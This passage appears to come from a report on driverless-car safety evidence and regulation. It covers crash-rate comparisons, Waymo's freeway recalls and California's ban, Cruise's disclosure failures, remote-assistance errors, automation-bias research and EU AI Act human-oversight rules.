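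In a simplified version, a car travels at speed v, and a child appears at distance d. After a reaction time t, the driver brakes with deceleration a. If the car can't stop in time, then

impact speed² = v² − 2a × (d − vt)

Suppose the child appears 6 metres ahead and the brakes slow the car by 7 metres per second every second. The attentive driver reacts in 0.7 seconds and the software in 0.3. These figures are invented and are not estimates for the Santa Monica crash.

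| Speed when the child appears | Attentive driver | Software |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | Hits at about 16 mph | Hits at about 5 mph |
| 15 mph | Hits at about 12 mph | Stops in time |
| 10 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time |

At 17 mph the software does far better than the attentive driver, but an attentive driver who had already slowed to 10 mph would have done even better. A comparison that starts when the child appears, with both at the same speed, tests only their reactions and not whether the car should have been going more slowly.

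The crash happened where the speed limit was 25 mph, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph school zone. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened the agency's investigation, notes that it was drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The agency is asking whether the car used "appropriate caution" in those conditions. A careful parent might well have slowed down before seeing any child in the road.

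### Testing the software before release

Outsiders can also test how a car behaves before it carries passengers. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two such tests developed by researchers at the University of Michigan. The first resembles a driving test, with set tasks such as turning left across traffic, at several levels of difficulty. The software fails a task if there is even one collision.

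The second puts the software in simulated traffic. Dangerous events are so rare in ordinary traffic that simulating enough of them would take too long. The researchers therefore make other road users behave badly more often, then correct for this. Suppose a driver runs a red light in front of the car on 1 in 10,000 laps in normal traffic, but on 1 in 10 laps in the simulation. Each resulting crash then counts as one thousandth of a crash. This gives an estimate for normal traffic from far fewer laps.

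Liu and colleagues tried both tests on Autoware, free driving software that many researchers use. It passed 6 of the 14 tasks. When a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk, as the girl in Santa Monica did, Autoware collided in 79% of runs. In simulated traffic it had about 3 crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The simulation also exposed a fault that left the car stuck in a roundabout when another vehicle merged at a particular position. The developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it.

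The researchers tested a Tesla running version 12.5.5 of its Full Self-Driving software on a real track with a dummy car and a dummy child. It passed all ten cases. This is limited evidence, because software that failed 26% of such cases would still have a 5% chance of passing ten in a row.

The results for Autoware provide little evidence about commercial robotaxis. The researchers gave it the exact positions of other road users instead of making it detect them, and they tested its obedience to traffic law only at traffic lights. The list of tasks would need to grow as investigators find new kinds of failure, such as the illegal school-bus passes.

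### Companies that publish too little to compare

Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). Tesla and Amazon's Zoox do not share theirs, Hughes (2026) writes in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*. They still have to report crashes in the US, so researchers can count their crashes but can't calculate a crash rate. The IIHS study found ten Zoox crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police, which would be more than twice the human rate if Zoox's cars had driven 1 million miles, but a quarter of it if they had driven 10 million.

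In December 2025, Scanlon and colleagues knew of no developer except Waymo that had released both crash and mileage data detailed enough for researchers to calculate crash rates. That would mean Chinese operators such as Baidu had not done so either, and their crashes in China are not in the US database. Waymo's results are therefore not evidence that driverless cars in general are safer than human drivers, and there is no comparable public evidence that Tesla's or Baidu's cars are safer.

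## Who can stop a driverless fleet: permits, crash reports and recalls

In the US, a company does not need federal approval to carry passengers in driverless cars. Federal agencies mostly step in after something has gone wrong, and some states issue permits that they can later restrict or withdraw. California used that power in November 2026 to take Waymo's driverless cars off its freeways.

### Who has which powers

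| Body | Before the cars carry passengers | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Certifies that its own vehicles meet federal standards | Can change the software, pause the service or issue a recall |
| NHTSA | Approves only exemptions from those standards | Collects crash reports, investigates defects, can order a recall |
| NTSB | No role | Investigates and makes recommendations |
| California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Grants or refuses permits | Can restrict, suspend or revoke permits |

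The federal standards cover equipment such as brakes and airbags, not how well software drives. For nearly a decade, NHTSA has encouraged companies to submit assessments of their own safety. These are voluntary, and the agency neither approves nor comments on them, according to *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington.

NHTSA usually gets a recall by investigating until the company agrees to one. If the company refuses, the agency can order a recall, which the company can challenge in court. The NTSB is investigating the collision with the child in Santa Monica, but it cannot make Waymo follow its recommendations.

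Rules also vary by place. Washington, DC, allows tests only with a safety driver, and a bill there would permit a limited service of at most 800 vehicles by 2028, according to FOX 5 DC's *Updated DC bill aims to regulate autonomous vehicles by 2028* (2026). Ohio has no driverless cars yet, but a bill there would require robotaxi companies to carry $1 million in insurance and make a car's owner responsible for its traffic violations, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio lawmakers push to get ahead of driverless car regulations*.

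### What companies must report

NHTSA has required companies to report driverless crashes since 2021. The current version of the requirement, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and sets these deadlines:

| Result of the crash | Report due |
|---|---|
| A death, hospital treatment, an opened airbag, a towed vehicle, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable person | Within five days |
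| Other crashes with damage of more than $1,000 | By the 15th of the following month |
| Less damage, if the driverless car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | By the 15th of the following month |

An earlier one-day deadline no longer applies, according to Mayer Brown (2025), another law firm. The $1,000 threshold is also new. It mainly excludes minor crashes in which another vehicle hit the driverless car, so reported crashes could fall after June 2025 without the cars driving any better. Companies no longer have to file a report for a month without crashes, and if two companies share responsibility for a car, usually only one has to report.

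A company that reports late or untruthfully can face a penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, and up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. The company can ask NHTSA to keep confidential the software version, whether the car was within its approved conditions, and the written description of the crash. The order expires in April 2028 unless NHTSA renews it.

The order applies only to crashes, which it defines as physical impacts that cause, or allegedly cause, damage, injury or death. A company therefore has to report that its driverless car dented a traffic barrel, but not that the car sped past a road crew without touching anything.

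### Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. Its cars started entering construction zones the following spring:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars drive past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones |
| 20 April | A Waymo safety committee starts reviewing the incidents, and restricts freeway driving until changes are in place |
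| 18 May | Seven cars in the Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes |
| 19 May | The committee restricts freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Waymo's Safety Board decides to recall 3,871 vehicles |
| 16–29 June | Waymo installs new software, and begins returning cars to freeways on 25 June |
| 1 October–6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three more incidents in closed lanes |
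| 11 November | California bans Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files a second recall, covering 4,488 vehicles |

The dates up to June come from Waymo's amended recall filing with NHTSA, and the autumn incidents come from AutoSpies' summary of the second filing. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) puts the return to freeways in July.

The cars in Phoenix missed signs, while those in the Bay Area drove between cones marking the closure. Better information about planned closures could prevent the Phoenix mistake without preventing the Bay Area one. The June software was meant to recognise construction zones more reliably, give them more weight against other freeway hazards, and slow the car if it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote workers to help a car that was already in a construction zone.

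Waymo restricted freeway driving in May, the day after the seven cars entered closed lanes. The company called the June recall voluntary and said it had notified regulators itself, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026). But more incidents followed both its April changes and its June software update. The June update may still have helped. Waymo extended its freeway service to Austin in September, and without freeway mileage figures, nobody outside the company can tell whether incidents per mile rose or fell.

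The crash-reporting order did not help here. Waymo said the autumn incidents involved no collisions or injuries, and it mentioned none in its June filing. Recall law also covers defects that have not yet caused a crash, and a company must notify NHTSA within five working days of deciding that a defect exists. Waymo's June report was dated four days after its decision, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). But the recall could not guarantee that the repair would work.

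California acted within days of two further incidents. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic, and an officer swerved in front of the car to slow it down (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

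The DMV restricted Waymo's permit on 11 November and announced the restriction on 17 November. It said the company's driverless freeway operations "pose an imminent hazard to public safety", and that the latest incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and fixes. To get the freeway ban lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

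The ban covers only California. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that Waymo also chose to suspend passenger trips on freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, and said it would continue testing on freeways with people behind the wheel. The Straits Times reports that Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy when it filed the second recall.

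Twenty-four incidents without a collision or injury are weak evidence that such incidents are safe. If each one had a 12% chance of ending in a collision, there would still be about a 5% chance of none in 24. Some of the cars also entered the same closure together, so the incidents were not all independent. Waymo's good crash record excludes freeways, so it doesn't settle whether these incidents are safe either.

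### California's powers since April 2026

California adopted new rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the department can limit a fleet's size, area, hours or types of road, or require a person in each car, without suspending the whole permit. It must normally give 30 days' notice before suspending a permit, but can act at once if it finds an imminent hazard. The company can then request a hearing, which must take place within 21 days, and the restriction stays in force in the meantime.

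The DMV can also immediately suspend vehicles under an open federal recall of their driving software. Waymo's second freeway recall appears to cover its entire driverless fleet, so the DMV could have stopped every Waymo car in California over a problem that occurs only on freeways, but it has let the cars continue on city streets. Such a broad power might make a company reluctant to file a recall, although federal law does not let it delay reporting a known safety defect.

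To get a permit for a driverless passenger service, a company must test its cars for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one. It must also submit a safety case, which is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe. The DMV itself assesses the safety case and can bring in outside experts. It must be satisfied that the cars pose no "unreasonable risk". Covington points out that the rules don't define this term.

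A company with a permit must drive another 25,000 test miles and then get new approval before it makes any of seven kinds of change, including driving on a new type of road, entering a new area or raising the top speed by more than 15 mph. Software updates are not on the list, even though one caused the school-bus defect. Another 25,000 test miles would probably not have revealed that defect, which led to only about one ticket every 1.2 million miles.

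Other rules help the DMV learn of dangerous driving that does not end in a crash. Since July 2026, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a notice. The company must pass the notice on to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it urgent. The DMV can also demand an explanation of an incident it learns about from a credible online report, such as a video. Companies with a deployment permit must report their mileage every quarter. If the DMV publishes these figures, researchers could calculate crash rates in California for companies that don't release their mileage voluntarily.

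Emergency officials in California can now declare an area off limits to driverless cars. A company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area, and must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Such an order could keep more cars from driving into a blackout, but a car already stuck at a junction might still not move after receiving the instruction.

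Robotaxi companies in California also answer to the state's Public Utilities Commission. After the DMV approved new service areas for Waymo in November 2025, Waymo (2026) asked the commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan.

### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

Permits work only if the company tells the regulator what happened. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

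The DMV said Cruise first showed it only the video up to the initial stop, and that another agency told it about the dragging. Cruise said it had shown the full video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that staff had tried to play the full video, but that a poor internet connection had probably prevented some officials from seeing it properly. The staff had not mentioned the dragging.

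The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because it concluded that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled 950 cars. It had also omitted the dragging from its reports to NHTSA. In 2024 it agreed to pay the agency a $1.5 million penalty and, separately, to pay a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December. A California State Assembly document lists Cruise as having lost its permits to carry passengers and to test without a driver.

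The penalties were small for General Motors, which had spent billions of dollars on Cruise. Losing the permits and regulators' trust hurt the company far more. A human driver had caused the first collision, so a full account of the crash might have led to a recall and a much shorter suspension.

California's new rules still allow immediate suspension for misrepresenting safety information, and the DMV can require video and sensor data after a collision. The rules specifically require cars to keep sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision, but Cruise's most serious failure came after the collision. The DMV can also ask for later recordings if the company has kept them.

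### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car's front passenger seat. In California, it offered rides with a person at the wheel, partly because it then had a permit only to test with a driver.

In August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's crash reports because some had arrived months after the crashes. The late reports covered cars using Tesla's driver-assistance software, which requires a human driver to pay attention. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed. The company also asked NHTSA to keep the written descriptions of its 2025 robotaxi crashes confidential, so outsiders could see that the crashes had happened but couldn't read Tesla's account of them.

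Tesla later launched the Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi designed without a steering wheel or pedals, in Austin. NHTSA opened an investigation into it one day later, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*. The timing is not evidence of a defect. An investigation lets the agency demand records and can lead to a recall, but it doesn't stop a company from carrying passengers in the meantime.

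### Bills in Congress

The proposed SELF DRIVE Act would be the first US federal law specifically on the safety of driverless vehicles, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). It would set federal safety standards, override state laws on driverless vehicles and allow cars without steering wheels, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026).

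A House subcommittee advanced the bill by 12 votes to 11 in February 2026. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports that Debbie Dingell, a Democrat who had co-sponsored the bill, withdrew her support and voted against it. In testimony for the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, Brooks (2026) said some of the vehicle bills under discussion would weaken federal safety powers and remove state and local protections. One national standard would be simpler for companies to follow than many state rules. But unless Congress kept the states' permit powers or gave NHTSA similar ones, the override could prevent a state from doing what California did in November.

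A separate $580 billion bill, mainly to fund roads, bridges, transit and rail, includes a federal framework for driverless trucks and buses. A House committee approved the whole bill 62 to 2 in May (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*). Manufacturers would have to show in a safety case that their vehicles are at least as safe as those with human drivers. The bill would also write NHTSA's crash-reporting rules for driverless trucks and buses into regulation, so the rules would no longer depend on a temporary order.

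The Trump administration is drafting rules for how driverless vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). A bill introduced in July would set national standards to keep the vehicles from obstructing emergency crews, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026).

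### Approval before use in Britain and China

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government has to authorise a vehicle before it can legally drive itself, and a named company must take responsibility for how it drives. The Act's safety principles must be written with the aim of making these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, which is a stricter test than matching the average human crash rate.

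The British government must also monitor authorised vehicles on the road, and it can suspend or withdraw an authorisation. It can act on traffic offences as well as crashes, so driving into a closed lane could count against a company even if nobody was hurt. Withholding safety information is a crime under the Act, with heavier penalties if someone is killed or seriously injured as a result. In 2025 the government said it aimed to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027 and to allow pilot services under separate permits from spring 2026.

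In China, the industry ministry approves vehicle models, while cities decide where robotaxis can operate. Companies typically test with a safety driver, then without one, and then offer paid rides. In December 2025 the ministry approved the first two models that can drive themselves in limited conditions with a driver ready to take over. Since 2021 its policy has barred manufacturers from adding or updating automated driving functions online without approval.

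A rule like that would have given officials a chance to examine the Waymo update that caused the school-bus defect, though to find the defect they would have had to test the update near a stopped school bus. The rule could also delay repairs. Waymo began installing its construction-zone fix eight days after deciding on the June recall. If approval had taken two months, the cars would have had to stay off freeways longer or keep driving there with a known defect. Chinese operators publish too little crash and mileage data to show whether approving updates in advance has made their cars safer.

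## When a person is asked to check the machine

Companies often have a person check some automated decisions to catch errors, and many laws require this. The person checking can also introduce a mistake. In Austin on 12 January 2026, a remote worker gave a wrong answer to a Waymo car that had stopped for a school bus.

### The question about the school bus

At about 7:55 that morning, the bus stopped to pick up students on a road with two through lanes in each direction. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. The Waymo car, empty and coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop, according to the NTSB's preliminary account. Three other drivers then passed the bus. The car's software sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth driver passed, and a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the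 extended stop arms, and a fifth driver followed it.

Waymo's remote workers can watch and rewind live video, but they only advise the car. Waymo says its software keeps using its own sensors before and after it receives advice, and can stop if that is safest. In Austin, the software had already made the right choice, but the car moved after a worker wrongly answered no. The NTSB has not yet determined why the worker answered no or how much weight the software gave the answer.

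A system can go wrong by trusting people who are usually right. Suppose the software puts the chance of active signals at 90%, and remote workers answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active falls to:

(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 0.16

A 16% chance of driving illegally past children is still far too high, so a cautious rule would keep the car waiting or send the question to a second worker. If the software accepted the first answer, the car would drive on. The 98% is also an average, and workers may do worse on the unclear images that the software sends them.

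### What the companies told the Senate

Three weeks after the incident, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts wrote to seven driverless vehicle companies about their remote workers. All seven declined to disclose how often these workers help the cars, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The companies differ in what they let remote workers do:

| Company | Where the workers are | Usual delay each way | What they can do |
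|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | 150 milliseconds in the US, 250 abroad | Answer questions, suggest a path |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Not disclosed | Change the car's path, and drive it at up to 10 mph as a last resort |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 milliseconds | Suggest or approve manoeuvres |
| Aurora (trucks) | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not disclosed | Give information and advice |

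Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Such a delay matters most for Tesla, whose workers can drive the cars, although only at low speed, and much less when a worker is just answering a question about a stationary bus.

The office also asked whether the worker in the Austin case had a US driving licence or saw outdated video. A missing licence is an unlikely explanation because the worker was in Michigan, and the staff without US licences are in the Philippines, where about half of Waymo's remote workforce is based. Outdated video is also unlikely to be the cause, since the stop arms were still extended when the car passed and slightly older video would have shown them extended too.

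In February, Waymo had 3,000 cars and one remote worker on duty for every 43 of them. Whether that is enough depends on how often the cars need help, which Waymo considers a trade secret. The company also withheld its records of incidents involving remote assistance. In an earlier letter, Markey cited a former Waymo remote worker who reportedly had to intervene about 30 times a day, whereas the company had reported 21 disengagements of its software in all of 2020. The two figures may measure different things.

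The replies give more detail on how companies manage the workers. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, describes 12-hour shifts with breaks away from the desk. Waymo says it measures how often workers are correct and how long they take, reviews a sample of their answers, and suspends their certification after a mistake until they retrain. An outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, checked the programme's training and procedures in 2025. Waymo did not tell the senator what share of answers are wrong, the figure that would show whether the procedures work.

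Markey asked NHTSA to investigate, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). California has since passed a law that takes effect in July 2028. It will require remote drivers to work in the US and hold a licence valid in California, and will require companies to have enough communications capacity for their busiest moments, according to CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026). The bill's sponsor had pointed to the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, which reportedly stalled about 1,500 Waymo cars. Emergency crews waited up to 53 minutes for help from driverless car companies, according to the Office of Senator Dave Cortese's *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*.

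According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill applied the location and licence rules to remote assistants as well as remote drivers. It also required one remote worker for every five robotaxis, so a fleet of 3,000 would have needed 600. The final rule on location and licences mentions only remote drivers, and Waymo says its workers never drive. Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that supplying even one input the car needs can make someone a driver. If courts accepted that argument, the law could cover Waymo's staff in the Philippines.

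### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls the resulting mistakes errors of commission when people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. The Austin mistake was not clearly either kind, because the prompt did not suggest an answer. By contrast, a loan officer or security analyst usually sees the software's verdict first.

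Even experts can follow a wrong suggestion on work they do every day. In an experiment described in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

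People may be deferring to advice, whoever gives it. In another experiment in the same paper, all the advice came from humans, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made people less accurate under either label.

In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked online participants to predict whether borrowers would repay their loans, with and without a computer's risk estimate. The estimate made the predictions more accurate. But participants could not tell how accurate their own predictions or the software's were, and they did not rely on the software more when it performed better.

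Their second experiment, *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021), had 2,140 participants. Some of them decided who should get a government loan for home improvements, weighing the risk of default against the loan's benefits. Seeing the software's estimate made them more cautious about risk, which reduced the aid they gave by 8.3%. A reviewer can therefore believe an accurate estimate and still make a worse decision by giving too much weight to default risk, the only factor the software estimates.

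Recent experiments have found smaller effects, or effects that depend on the task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public. Participants identified an object, saw advice, and could then change their answer. They switched to follow wrong AI advice 9.0% of the time in one group and 3.9% in the other. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They corrected fewer of the wrong labels when correcting them took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI.

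### When people do catch the errors

Many experiments on automation bias use people with little reason to care about the answer. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used paid online workers, on tasks such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing tasks similar to their usual work found much weaker bias or none. Green and Chen's participants were not professional lenders, so their results may overstate the problem in a bank, but the radiologists were experts doing familiar work.

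Records from real workplaces also show people resisting bad advice. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overruling it could require a supervisor's approval. They could compare the score with the caller's account and the family's records.

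Judges in a field experiment also made better decisions than the software would have made alone. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) tested a risk score meant to help judges decide whether an arrested person should have to pay cash bail. Researchers chose at random which cases came with the score. Having the score did not make the judges' decisions more accurate.

### Why a rare error gets through

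Suppose a reviewer handles 400 automated decisions in an eight-hour shift, and four of them, or 1%, are wrong. That allows 72 seconds per case. If a proper check takes five minutes, the reviewer has time to check only 96 cases, and a random choice of 96 would include about one of the four errors.

More time would not necessarily improve the reviewer's record. Suppose two reviewers each have all the time they need. One approves everything. The other catches three quarters of the errors but also overturns 2% of the correct decisions:

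| | Approves everything | Checks carefully |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Correct decisions overturned | 0 of 396 | 8 of 396 |
| Wrong decisions at the end of the shift | 4 | 9 |

An employer who counted only mistakes would prefer the reviewer who approves everything. If e is the software's error rate, d the share of errors that the reviewer catches and w the share of correct decisions that the reviewer overturns, checking reduces the number of mistakes only if:

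e × d > (1 − e) × w

With an error rate of 1% and a catch rate of 75%, the reviewer must overturn fewer than about 0.76% of correct decisions to reduce the total number of errors. That limit is too strict if missing an error does more harm than overturning a correct decision. If it did ten times as much harm, the careful reviewer's shift would cause 18 units of harm and the other reviewer's 40.

Warning signs are also easier to dismiss when errors are rare. Suppose something looks odd in 80% of wrong decisions and 5% of correct ones. If 20% of decisions are wrong, a case that looks odd has an 80% chance of being wrong. If 1% are wrong, the chance is only 14%. At that error rate, a reviewer who dismisses the odd-looking cases will be right about six times out of seven, and each correct dismissal will give them another reason to trust the software.

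In the mammogram experiment, 30% of the suggestions were wrong. Researchers need many errors to measure anything with a few dozen participants. People who review a good system at work see far fewer errors, so they may be less watchful than participants in an experiment.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs enough time to look for evidence of an error. Research on time pressure is mixed, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) concludes that its effect may depend on the task. The difficulty of checking may also matter. A remote worker who can see that a stop arm is out needs only seconds, but an analyst may need an hour to find out whether an odd login was an attack.

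Independent information helps if the reviewer forms a view of it before seeing the software's answer. Researchers call this cognitive forcing, and *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that it reduces over-reliance. In Bono's trial of Microsoft's email agent, analysts who first saw a wrong "harmless" verdict missed far more threats than analysts working alone. A lender could have staff read an application and record a decision before showing them the score, although this would lose much of the time the score saves. Explanations from the software are less dependable because they can increase over-reliance, though they tend to reduce it if they make the answer much easier to check than to work out from scratch.

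Reviewers also need the authority to stop people or systems from acting on the machine's output. A security analyst has this authority when a containment action needs the analyst's approval. In Baltimore County, staff cancelled a weapon alert, but that did not stop the principal from reporting it to the police. Formal authority also has little effect if reviewers rarely use it. In the SCHUFA case, banks could have lent to people with poor scores but almost never did.

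Finally, reviewers need to find out when they were wrong. Waymo can replay the video and correct a remote worker's answer. A loan officer who agrees with a mistaken refusal will probably never hear about it, because an applicant who gets no loan can't show that they would have repaid it. Years of this work can make the officer more confident without making them better at spotting the software's mistakes.

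### Green's objection to requiring human review

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee software that governments use. It argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them, so the policies give false reassurance. An agency can defend a faulty system by pointing to the person who reviews it, and that person can get the blame for failures instead of the officials who bought the system or the company that built it.

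The evidence from the hotline and the judges weakens the first step, because some people do catch errors or decide better than the software. It does not defeat the objection, because those results come from particular workplaces and an agency can't assume its own staff will do as well. Green does not propose removing people, but wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review before the system goes into use.

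That standard would be demanding for a private company too. Waymo could meet part of it by publishing how often remote workers answer wrongly and how often the cars reject a wrong answer. The Austin case shows only that a car once accepted a wrong answer.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, ignore or reverse a decision, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article names. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them support.

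High-risk systems include credit-scoring models and systems that place targeted job adverts or identify people remotely by their faces. Driverless cars come under the EU's vehicle-approval laws instead, and software used only for cybersecurity mostly falls outside the high-risk category. Article 14 will therefore apply to a bank's loan model but not directly to a Waymo car or an automatic lockout.

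The rules for face recognition also require at least two qualified people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can exempt police and border forces where it considers this disproportionate. If each reviewer wrongly accepts 40% of false matches, and their mistakes are independent, only 16% will get past both. But two people looking at the same blurry photo may well make the same mistake, and if they always did, the second check would catch no false matches that the first had missed.

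An inspector can verify some of Article 14 directly, by testing whether a stop button works or checking training records to see who attended. Establishing whether a reviewer remains aware of automation bias is much harder. Developers of credit-scoring systems will also assess their own compliance, with no outside body approving the system first.

The number of decisions that reviewers overturn is a poor test of how well they check the software. If 4 of 400 decisions are wrong, a reviewer who overturns four may have found every error, or may have missed them all and overturned four correct decisions. A low number could mean that the software is excellent or that nobody is really checking.

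A better test would mix cases with known errors into the reviewer's ordinary work. If a reviewer caught 35 of 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate would be 70%, with a 95% interval of about 56% to 81%. At an error rate of 1%, it would take about 5,000 ordinary cases to get 50 natural errors, and someone would still have to identify them. The planted cases would need to look real, and the bank would have to make sure they didn't affect any actual applicant. Article 14 does not explicitly require such a test or set a minimum catch rate, so a developer could provide every control the article lists without knowing how many errors reviewers miss.
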